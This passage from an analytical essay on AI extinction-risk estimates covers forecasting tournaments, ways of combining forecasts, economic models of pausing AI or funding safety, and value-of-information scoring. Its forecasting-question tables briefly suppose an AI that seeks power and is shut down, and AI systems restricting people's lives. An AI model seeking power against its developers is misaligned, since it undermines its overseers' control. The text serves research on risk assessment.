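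Respondents' general outlook also seems to matter. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons too. Karger says they may share a considered view that the world is fragile, or may just be too pessimistic, and that the data can't show which. A panel's estimate for AI may therefore depend partly on how many of its members are pessimistic in general.

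### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Tournament organisers normally pay forecasters for accuracy. They can't do so for extinction, because as long as it doesn't happen, nobody can tell whether 1% or one in a million was the right estimate. They also can't safely rely on forecasters with good records on other questions. *Is it so much to ask* notes that there is little good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

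Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a method called reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into teams and ask each team to predict another team's median answer. The organisers can score these predictions within days, even if the question is about 2100. A forecaster who expects the other team to be careful and well informed should expect its answer to be close to the truth, so her best strategy is to estimate the truth herself.

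This reasoning fails if the forecasters all expect one another to choose a convenient number. If that number is 5%, none of them can gain by answering anything else, whatever they believe. The organisers therefore need rules that prevent collusion and discourage lazy guessing. They also have to choose the right people for the forecasters to make predictions about. Karger notes that someone asked what a random New Yorker thinks about a complicated subject might do best to answer 50%.

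In one test, researchers divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and gave them questions that would soon have answers. They paid one group for accuracy and another for predicting what superforecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring, and offered the third no such reward. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. But nobody can repeat this test for extinction, and if the superforecasters are all wrong about it in the same way, reciprocal scoring rewards people for repeating the mistake.

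According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants in the tournament could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and in some cases for predicting their peers' forecasts. The extinction figures that people usually quote earned no reward, because they are the participants' own beliefs.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of extinction from every source. This is some evidence for the sceptics, but only if people who are better at predicting opinions about extinction also estimate its probability more accurately, which nobody has shown.

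Organisers can also check whether forecasts are consistent with each other. AI Impacts' respondents, as a group, failed such a check because they gave high answers to the question about control. Passing a check does little to show that forecasts are reliable, however. Both rounds of the public survey passed one, since the median for extinction from AI was lower than the median for extinction from all causes, yet answers in the two rounds differed by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

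### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The remaining approach is to check who was right about nearer events. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions whose answers had become known. Four of the questions concerned AI, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

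| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt that had a similar result. Between 2021 and 2023, superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated AI's scores by the widest margin. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters were still guessing too low.

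These results suggest that knowing about machine learning helps people forecast how fast AI will improve. But the four questions aren't independent tests, because general progress in AI probably affected the outcomes of all four. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general expectation of rapid technological change, which happened to be right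 for AI.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their beliefs about long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. The follow-up therefore gives no reason to prefer either the AI specialists' 3% estimate for extinction or the superforecasters' 0.38%. Karger had partly expected this in 2024, because people who disagreed about extinction had made surprisingly similar short-term forecasts. He compared the problem to looking at the start of an exponential curve, which is hard to tell from a flat line.

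Near-term accuracy is also a poor guide here because a simple rule that always predicts no change can score well, even though it would never predict an unprecedented disaster, however close one was. Individual participants failed to beat that rule, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

Whether AI kills everyone also depends on matters outside machine learning, such as how governments would respond to a dangerous system. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers may lack both forecasting experience and knowledge of these non-technical factors. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully. Grace agrees that people should treat the answers as rough estimates, but argues that without them policymakers would still rely on somebody's guess, probably an unstated one from someone who knows less about AI.

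The institute can score another batch of the tournament's questions in 2030, which will provide some further evidence. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Combining the answers

On the near-term questions, the median of the participants' forecasts was clearly more accurate than individual forecasts, by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. For extinction, nobody can check which way of combining forecasts works best, and the choice can change the estimate a lot.

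Five invented forecasts of extinction, 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, have a median of 5% and a mean of 13.2%. Another method, the geometric mean of odds, gives 2.2%. It converts each probability to odds by dividing it by the probability that the event won't happen, so 10% becomes 1/9. It then multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability. With equal weights, this method is the same as Lohn's logarithmic pooling. The table shows what happens when one forecaster gives a different answer.

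| Change to the five forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 13.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.01% becomes one in 30 million | 5% | 13.2% | 0.45% |
| 5% becomes 10% | 10% | 14.2% | 2.6% |
| 50% becomes 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 3.4% |

These problems therefore affect the three methods differently. If the response scale leads sceptics to answer in millionths, the geometric mean of odds is affected most. Rounding between 5% and 10% has the most effect on the median, and a few extremely worried volunteers have the most effect on the mean.

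A single answer of 0% would make the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever the other answers were. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's forecasts, therefore leaves zeros out, but this excludes the most confident sceptics from the average.

The method of combining forecasts can also change a policy decision. The ten-year pause in the earlier example was worthwhile only if the risk was above 4%. A government using the median or mean of the original five forecasts would choose the pause, but one using the geometric mean of odds would reject it.

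## How the best choice varies with the probability in economic models

The ten-year pause has a threshold of 4%. Other decisions have different thresholds, and some, such as how much to spend on safety, have no single threshold. Simple economic models can show how much each kind of decision depends on the probability of extinction, and what else it depends on.

### Proceeding or delaying

A government can let companies deploy a powerful AI system now or make them wait. Call the extinction risk of proceeding p. Waiting would remove a fraction f of that risk but do some harm of its own, c, measured as the extinction risk that would be equally bad. Proceeding has an expected loss of p, and delaying has an expected loss of c + (1 − f)p. Delaying is better if c is smaller than fp, so the decision threshold is

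p* = c / f

For the ten-year pause, this is 2% divided by one half, or 4%.

Suppose the government's estimate is 5%, and a study has an even chance of lowering it to 2% or raising it to 8%. The two results have to average 5%, because a government that expected its estimate to rise should raise it now. Without the study, the government pauses, and its expected loss is 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 points. With the study, it pauses only if the estimate rises to 8%, and its expected loss is then 6 points. If the estimate falls to 2%, it proceeds, and its expected loss is 2 points instead of the 3 it would be with a pause. The average loss with the study is 4 points, so the study is worth half a point of extinction risk, or 40 million lives in expectation.

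A short delay for testing might also halve the risk but do only a quarter as much harm. Its threshold is 1%, below both possible results, so the government would order the tests whatever the study found, and the study would be worth nothing.

| Harm done by the delay | Threshold | Best choice at 5% | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | Delay | 0 |
| 2% | 4% | Delay | 0.5 points |
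| 2.5% | 5% | Either | 0.75 points |
| 3.5% | 7% | Proceed | 0.25 points |
| 5% | 10% | Proceed | 0 |

The study is most valuable to a government that considers its options equally good. People who argue that any risk above 1% is enough are in effect claiming that all the important decisions are like the one in the first row.

Studying how much of the risk a pause would remove could be worth as much as studying the risk itself. If the government was sure that the risk was 5% but thought the pause equally likely to remove 20% or 80% of it, finding out which would also be worth half a point, because the government would proceed if the answer was 20% and pause if it was 80%.

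### How much to spend

Governments can raise or lower spending a little at a time, so even a small change in the risk can change the best amount. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI and asks what share of GDP people should spend on making it safer. He was partly inspired by the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

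In his model, a single danger of extinction arrives at the end of a period, normally ten years. Until then, people can consume less and spend the money on lowering the risk. They care only about the rest of their own lives, not about future generations. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good as it would if people consumed it. If s is the share of GDP they spend on mitigation, this condition becomes

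s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum for effectiveness and 1% a reasonable benchmark for the risk. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is around 180 times the average American's annual consumption of $56,000. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the best share is also about 1.8%.

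In the full model, each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before. The baseline case assumes that half of the risk is avoidable and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. With these assumptions, Jones finds that people should spend 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 0.5%, 15.8% if it is 1% and 23.2% if it is 2%. If the risk is only 0.1%, they should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would do more good as consumption.

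The reason that spending rises so slowly is clearest in the model's sixth equation, which for the baseline is

e^(6.93s) = 6.93 × avoidable risk × value of life

The 6.93 measures how quickly spending removes the avoidable risk. The value of life starts at about 122 years' consumption, because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and because Jones discounts the future by 1% a year. It then shrinks by a factor of (1 − s)², since people who have spent more on safety have less left to consume and will pay less for further safety. Taking logarithms and inserting the numbers gives

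6.93s − 2 ln(1 − s) = ln(risk / 0.24%)

Spending therefore starts when the risk reaches about 0.24%. Every doubling of the risk after that adds 0.69 to the right-hand side, which raises the best share of GDP to spend by around 7 percentage points. A rise in risk from 10% to 20% therefore increases spending by about as much as a rise from 1% to 2%, although it adds ten times as many percentage points of risk.

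### The cost of ten years' spending

The spending amounts look far too high. Jones calculates that removing all the avoidable risk in the baseline case would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two thirds of that risk. The error seems to be that his equation counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating what people give up.

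Including the cost of all ten years has the same effect on the equation as dividing the risk by ten. The table shows both versions. Jones gives the first four results in the middle column, and the other figures come from putting different values into his equation.

| Extinction risk | Best share of GDP, counting one year's cost | Best share of GDP, counting ten years' cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
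| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 46.2% | 23.2% |

The correction matters a great deal to people who disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 5%. In the middle column, both figures justify enormous spending. In the last column, spending is worthwhile only once the risk reaches about 2.4%. A 5% risk therefore justifies some spending, but a 1% risk justifies none, because the first dollar would buy only 42 cents' worth of safety.

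Some AI safety work could still be worth funding if the risk is 1%. In Jones's baseline case, the first $1 billion the United States spent would lower the risk by roughly one in eight million. Greaves and MacAskill suggest a lower bound of one in 100,000 for well-targeted spending, which is about 80 times as high. Jones's formula doesn't allow for a few unusually cheap projects, so the zeros in the last column are a reason not to spend trillions of dollars, but spending the next billion well could still be worthwhile.

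The study that would move an estimate from 5% to 2% or 8% would also help set a budget. If all ten years' cost is counted, the government should spend 8.3% of GDP without the study. With the study, it could spend nothing if the risk was 2%, or 13.4% if the risk was 8%. Being able to adjust is worth about a quarter of a year's consumption per person, or $15,000 for each American.

### The risk compared with the effectiveness of mitigation

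The risk, the share of it that is avoidable and the value of life appear in the model's equation only as a product, so halving any one of them cuts the best level of spending from 15.8% to 8.3% of GDP. People who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about the budget because they value life differently. Giving some weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level to 29.5%. Both comparisons use Jones's own figures, which count one year's cost.

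The effectiveness of spending has a less obvious effect:

| Share of avoidable risk that one year's GDP would remove | Best share of GDP | Risk remaining, from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 0.57% |

People should spend less on mitigation if it works badly, because they get little for their money. They also have less reason to keep spending if it works very well, because they can remove most of the avoidable risk cheaply. At a risk of 1%, they should spend nothing if one year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the avoidable risk. That threshold rises to over 80% when all ten years' cost is included.

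Over these ranges, the effectiveness of mitigation changes the best share by about as much as halving or doubling the risk does. Researchers have studied effectiveness far less than the risk, which forecasters have at least tried to estimate. Jones has no comparable estimates of effectiveness and considers everything from 0% to 99%.

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen inputs. When the risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs. When the risk ranged from 0% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of runs in which it was best to spend nothing fell to 13%. Average risk was five times as high in the second case, but average spending was only about two and a half times as high. The spending averages include only one year's cost.

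Each run assumes that people know the inputs, so the averages don't show what someone who is unsure of them should spend. If only the risk is uncertain, a government that thinks it is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5% should spend as if it were 1%, because expected harm in this model is proportional to the risk. Better evidence would still be valuable, since it would let the government spend more if the risk is 1.5% and less if it is 0.5%.

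In Jones's model, a higher risk always justifies at least as much spending, partly because the danger comes only once. The philosophy paper *High risk, low reward* argues that high existential risk can make mitigation less valuable. If more dangers follow, people gain less by surviving this one. The effect is modest for people who count only their own lives. For example, if a further 20% risk of extinction arrived every ten years, a person with 30 years left after the first danger would lose about a fifth of those years in expectation. The effect is much larger for people who count a future lasting thousands of years.

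### Whether to use AI at all

Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), asks the more basic question of how much extinction risk would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. In its first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. A year of life is worth about six years' consumption to the average American, so the risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, they value a year of life at more years' consumption. They should stop using AI when the figure reaches ten, because the risk then cancels out the gain.

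How soon that happens depends on how much people benefit from extra consumption. With log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. In that case, people should use AI for 40 years, until consumption has risen 55-fold, and accept a total extinction risk of 33%.

Economists often assume that the benefit of extra consumption falls faster than log utility implies. They measure how fast with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. If it is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. If it is 3, they should stop after less than two and a half years, having accepted a 2% risk.

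In all three cases, if the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, people should never start using AI, because in the first year they would lose 12% and gain 10%. The highest risk at which they should start is about 1.7% a year. Below that, a lower annual risk can lead people to accept a higher total risk. With log utility and an annual risk of 0.5%, they should use AI for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction.

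Jones's second model treats the risk as a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting for three possible benefits.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
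| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The figures in the first two columns are low because wellbeing has a ceiling. When risk aversion is 2, an average American's wellbeing today is 6 on Jones's scale, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. When risk aversion is 3, the ceiling is 6.5. People would risk all 6 units to gain one unit or less, and ordinary growth would eventually bring much of that gain anyway.

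The benefit of living longer has no such ceiling. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and the 1% annual chance of dying brings the total to 2%. Halving mortality reduces the total to 1.5%, which makes a person's expected future a third more valuable even if they never get richer. That gain alone would justify a 25% chance of losing everything. The result depends on how much people value the distant future. With a much lower discount rate and infinite consumption, Jones finds that halving mortality justifies a risk of over 90%. Without the medical benefit, the same assumptions lower the limits for risk aversion of 2 and 3 to 3.1% and 0.9%.

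These thresholds show when the disagreement between forecasters matters. If AI offered only 10% growth, a society with a risk aversion of 3 should use it at the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% risk and refuse it at the AI specialists' 3%. A society with a risk aversion of 2 should use it at either risk. If AI would also halve mortality, even the 20% risk given by the worried group in the 2024 project would be acceptable. Evidence about AI's medical benefits could therefore settle whether to use AI even if forecasters still disagreed about the risk. The comparison is rough because the forecasts include the chance that nobody builds dangerous AI.

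Even then, using AI now might be worse than using it later. Jones's main models compare using AI with doing without it, and he notes that waiting could be better if people can make AI safer in the meantime. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a blog post that extends his work, adds the option of a pause. In August 2025, its author reported an error in the original code and said that, with the corrected code, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

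The best choice also depends on whose preferences count. In Jones's first model, with a risk aversion of 2, people who consume half as much as the average American should accept an extinction risk of up to 4% a year, more than twice the American limit, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Jones told Gilson (2024), in *At What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, that people in poorer countries might be more willing to accept the risk, and so might the entrepreneurs who design AI. He also said his results were neither predictions nor recommendations.

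### Why another model gives much lower limits

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question about AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people. They assume that such an AI takes control of the important decisions. If its goals match people's, consumption grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. If they don't, everyone dies at once. With a 3% discount rate and a risk aversion of 1.5, their preferred case, they find that people should accept this gamble only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage gives this as 0.0028%, apparently by mistake.)

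Growiec and Prettner's limit is about 45% with log utility and 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2. Jones's figures also fall as risk aversion rises, but much less, mainly because the models value life differently. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing to zero at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, which would be little more than a dollar a year for an average American.

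This assumption makes life extremely valuable compared with consumption. The last column below gives the limits if a year of life is worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's work, and nothing else changes.

| Risk aversion | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk | Same, if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 11 | 45% | 59% |
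| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

At American consumption levels, a value of 430 years implies that people would pay over $20 million for one more year of life. Jones uses $250,000. The claim that AI must be almost perfectly safe before anyone should use it depends mostly on the higher figure. Someone who used Jones's figure instead could accept a risk over fifty times as high in the preferred case.

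The 3% discount rate also has the strange effect that, in the preferred case, people should accept AI that is certain to kill everyone, as long as it does so at least 196 years after taking control. At that rate, everything after the 196th year has about 0.28% of the weight of the whole future, so losing it for certain is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay for safety if nobody could stop AI's development. With log utility, they find that people would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because in a world growing by 30% a year, consumption would return to its original level in about seven years. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety. But the 87.5% figure is the value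 of removing the whole risk, so to know how much more to spend, they would also need to know how much risk the money would remove.

### Dividing a budget among several dangers

A funder with a fixed budget may have to divide it between AI and other threats to humanity. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, point out that humanity has to survive all of these threats, so if they are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 9% × 40% = 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% adds eight times as many percentage points but gives an overall chance of only 4% × 80% = 3.2%.

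The best split of the budget depends on the chance of surviving each danger divided by the number of percentage points that spending the whole budget on it would add. The lower this ratio, the more money the danger should get. If either improvement in the example would take the whole budget, the ratios are 4/5 = 0.8 for the first danger and 40/40 = 1 for the second. The best plan is then to spend 60% on the first danger and 40% on the second, which gives a 3.92% chance of surviving both.

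If the risk from AI is as small as most estimates suggest, its exact level has little effect on how much risk a dollar for AI safety must remove to do as much good as a dollar spent on another danger. Suppose the other danger has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If the risk from AI is also 1%, the dollar for AI safety has to remove as many percentage points of risk as the other dollar. If the risk from AI is 10%, it has to remove 91% as many, and at 50% about half as many. A funder choosing between the two should therefore usually try to learn which project removes more risk per dollar before asking whether the risk from AI is 1% or 10%.

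That advice assumes that a project removes the same number of points whatever the level of risk. The estimate would matter a great deal for a project like the safety test that prevents a tenth of all catastrophes.

Elga and his colleagues also tested how well people solve such problems by asking members of the American public to divide an imaginary $100 million among three dangers. They analysed the answers of the 2,072 people who passed an attention check. Participants spread the money more evenly than they should have. They gave more to dangers where the money would achieve more, but paid too little attention to which dangers humanity was least likely to survive. Describing the problem in terms of survival, or showing how many times higher each chance of survival could be, didn't improve the answers.

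Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each with its effect on the total risk, so that they don't have to compare projects one by one. They haven't tested policymakers, and many of the problems they posed involved dangers that humanity would probably not survive. They also told participants that every dollar spent on a danger would reduce it by the same amount. Real projects usually have diminishing returns, so outside the experiment it often makes sense to spread money among several dangers.

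## Which findings experts say would change their estimates

In two projects between 2022 and 2024, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters and AI experts which future events would change their estimates of the risk, and by how much. In one, they interviewed experts to find informative questions. In the other, people who disagreed about AI looked for such questions together.

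### How to score a question

Some events would change forecasters' estimates enormously but will probably never happen, so the forecast value of information takes account of both the size of the change and its probability. Let U be the outcome being forecast, such as AI causing extinction by 2100, and let c be a nearer event that might be a crux. A forecaster states her present estimate P(U), the probability P(c) that the nearer event happens, and her estimate P(U|c) if it does. These three numbers determine her estimate if it doesn't.

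McCaslin and colleagues measure the size of a change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a change from an old estimate p to a new estimate q, it is

KL(q, p) = q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. If q is the right probability, KL(q, p) is the amount by which her score improves on average when she replaces p with q. The forecast value of information is the average of this improvement over both possible answers:

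VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

The most informative question possible would be to ask an oracle whether U will happen. The value of the oracle's answer is the entropy of U, a measure of how uncertain the forecaster is to begin with:

Maximum VOI = −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U))

Dividing the first amount by the second gives a question's percentage of the maximum, which can be compared between people with very different estimates. Before this division, an oracle's answer is worth about 70 times as much to someone whose estimate is 25% as to someone whose estimate is 0.1%, who is already almost sure what will happen.

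Rosenberg and colleagues used the same measure in the second project. In their example, a worried participant puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it does not happen, her estimate would rise to 29.7%.

| Result | Chance | New estimate | KL from 25% | Chance × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 20% | 6.2% | 0.1234 | 0.0247 |
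| It doesn't happen | 80% | 29.7% | 0.0057 | 0.0045 |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.0292 |

The maximum for an estimate of 25% is 0.5623, so this question is worth 5.2% as much as an oracle's answer. Rosenberg and colleagues give 5.29%. The difference is due to rounding; in one passage they write 6.1% instead of 6.2%, which gives 5.3%. The formula also reproduces the 2.08% they report for another example, in which someone whose estimate is 20% sees a 35% chance of a finding that would raise it to 28%. This confirms that their percentage is the entropy measure defined above.

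The question scores only 5%, but its answer would change the participant's estimate by 7.5 percentage points on average, a fifth of the 37.5 points that an oracle's answer would. The score is lower than a fifth because it is based on KL divergence, which roughly quadruples when a small change doubles.

The percentage also gives a lot of weight to changes in very low estimates. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about six times as much, relative to the maximum, as a rise from 15% to 18%. Rosenberg and colleagues intended something like this, because they think the first change is often more significant. But if the outcome is extinction, the first adds 8 million expected deaths and the second adds 240 million. A funder comparing expected deaths shouldn't use these scores to rank research projects.

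A high score also doesn't mean the answer would affect a decision. In the earlier example, a ten-year pause is worth supporting if the risk of extinction is above 4%. If we treat the worried participant's figures as estimates of extinction, she should support the pause whether her estimate is 6.2%, 25% or 29.7%. Rosenberg and colleagues' matching example for a sceptic starts at 1%, with a 20% chance of rising to 3.37% and an 80% chance of falling to 0.41%. It scores about 9.5%, but the sceptic should oppose the pause in either case because both estimates are below 4%.

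The answer to the worried participant's question would be useful to the government deciding whether to race for AGI, which would race only if its estimate of extinction risk were below 8%. The government thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer would lower its estimate from 25% to 6.2%. Racing would then be as good as cutting extinction risk by 0.9 percentage points. The expected benefit of getting the answer is therefore equivalent to a 0.18-point cut in risk, or about 14 million lives saved.

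### Why nobody can expect a study to raise their own estimate

The worried participant's two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, average exactly 25%, just as the two possible results of the government's study in the previous section had to average 5%. This has to be true for any question and any consistent person, because

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

U can happen either with c or without it, so the probabilities of those two cases add up to the probability of U. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants only for their estimates in the case where an event happens, and used this rule to calculate their estimates for the case where it doesn't.

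The worried participant can still think a small rise is more likely than a large fall. One superforecaster in the interview project, an outlier, expected a small fall and saw a large rise as unlikely. This forecaster gave a certain event a 0.5% chance of happening, and would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it did. That left a 99.5% chance that the estimate would fall to about 0.05%.

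The rule also limits the chance a confident sceptic can give to a large rise in her estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that her estimate will ever reach 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance that it will ever reach 20%. If she thought reaching 1% was more likely than that, the average of her possible future estimates would be above 0.1%, even if her estimate fell to zero in every other case.

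However, someone who disagrees with her about what will happen can expect her estimate to rise without being inconsistent. For example, the second project asked about the chance that independent evaluators would find certain dangerous abilities in AI by the end of 2030. The median sceptic put this at 1%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. The median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe was 1% if the evaluators found the abilities and 0.1% if they didn't. A worried participant who accepted those two figures should expect the sceptic's estimate to more than triple, to about 0.3%, while the sceptic should expect no change. A study's designers may therefore expect it to persuade people who don't themselves expect the result that would persuade them.

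### The search for informative questions

In the first project, the conditional trees study, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events and how each would change the probability of a later outcome. The interviewers usually asked for an event that was at least 10% likely and would greatly increase the person's estimate of extinction risk, then for others further in the future. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with precise criteria. They had offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

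Eight superforecasters, whose initial estimates of the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 averaged 0.25%, first spent about a minute rating each of the 75 questions. The researchers used those ratings, and colleagues' guesses about what worried experts would find informative, to choose 11 questions for forecasts of about 20 minutes each. They later added two questions they had initially rejected and some of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. In a separate group, 11 worried experts, whose estimates averaged 16.8%, each rated a random selection of the questions.

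For events due by 2030, the superforecasters found the interview questions nine times as informative on average as the popular ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). For later events the ratio was eleven, but the evidence was too weak to rule out chance. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Two of the popular questions, about AI-made films and language models playing chess, scored 0.00%.

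The table shows how the two groups scored some of the questions, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Event and deadline | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and a panel finds that the response hasn't noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat (2050) | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting, travelling, going online, or getting certain housing or jobs (2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
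| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power (2050) | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and fairly cheap (2030) | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high, experts find alignment very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention to safety (2070) | 0.54% | 10.19% |
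| No AI is both generally capable and, by the available signs, aligned (2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence (2040; a popular question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The best of the other popular questions was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence. It scored 0.28% with the superforecasters.

The ninefold advantage partly reflects one person's answer. The outlier described above gave the question about AI systems restricting people's lives a score of 25%. Without that answer, the question's average score falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the interview questions' advantage falls from ninefold to around sixfold.

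The comparison also favoured the interview questions because it mostly included those that had done well in the first round. As a check, the researchers picked two questions at random from the lower half of that round. These averaged 0.14% with the superforecasters, about the same as the ten popular questions' 0.12%. Two questions aren't enough to show that ordinary interview questions are no better than popular ones, but some of the benefit probably came from choosing among many questions. The choice wasn't very reliable either, since the question that scored highest with the superforecasters, about AI killing over a million people, was one of the two initially rejected.

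Only the superforecasters rated enough popular questions for a comparison. The worried experts rated only two, and the one about human-level AI ranked third among the six later events they considered. The ninefold figure therefore applies only to the superforecasters, who are sceptical generalists, and questions written to inform them might not help experts.

Only four to six experts rated any one question, and the difference between any two questions' average scores was not statistically significant in either group. The experts did give significantly higher scores to interview questions about later events (5.9% on average) than to those about events due by 2030 (0.63%, p = 0.043). If they're right, news from the next few years will resolve very little of their uncertainty.

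The same event could move the experts' and superforecasters' estimates in opposite directions. If no capable and aligned AI existed by 2070, the experts' estimates would rise by half on average, but the superforecasters' would fall by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all. Better evidence that extinction-level pathogens were feasible would nearly double the superforecasters' estimates but lower the experts' by a fifth.

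Several bad signs together would have a larger effect. Seven of the superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of four events from the table: restrictions on people's lives, the deaths of over a million people, a power-seeking AI being shut down, and feasible extinction-level pathogens. By then, their average estimate had risen to 0.94%, mainly because two of them had roughly quadrupled theirs since the earlier survey. If all four events happened, the average would rise to about 10%, still below the experts' starting average of 16.8%. If none happened, it would fall to about 0.3%.

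### The adversarial collaboration

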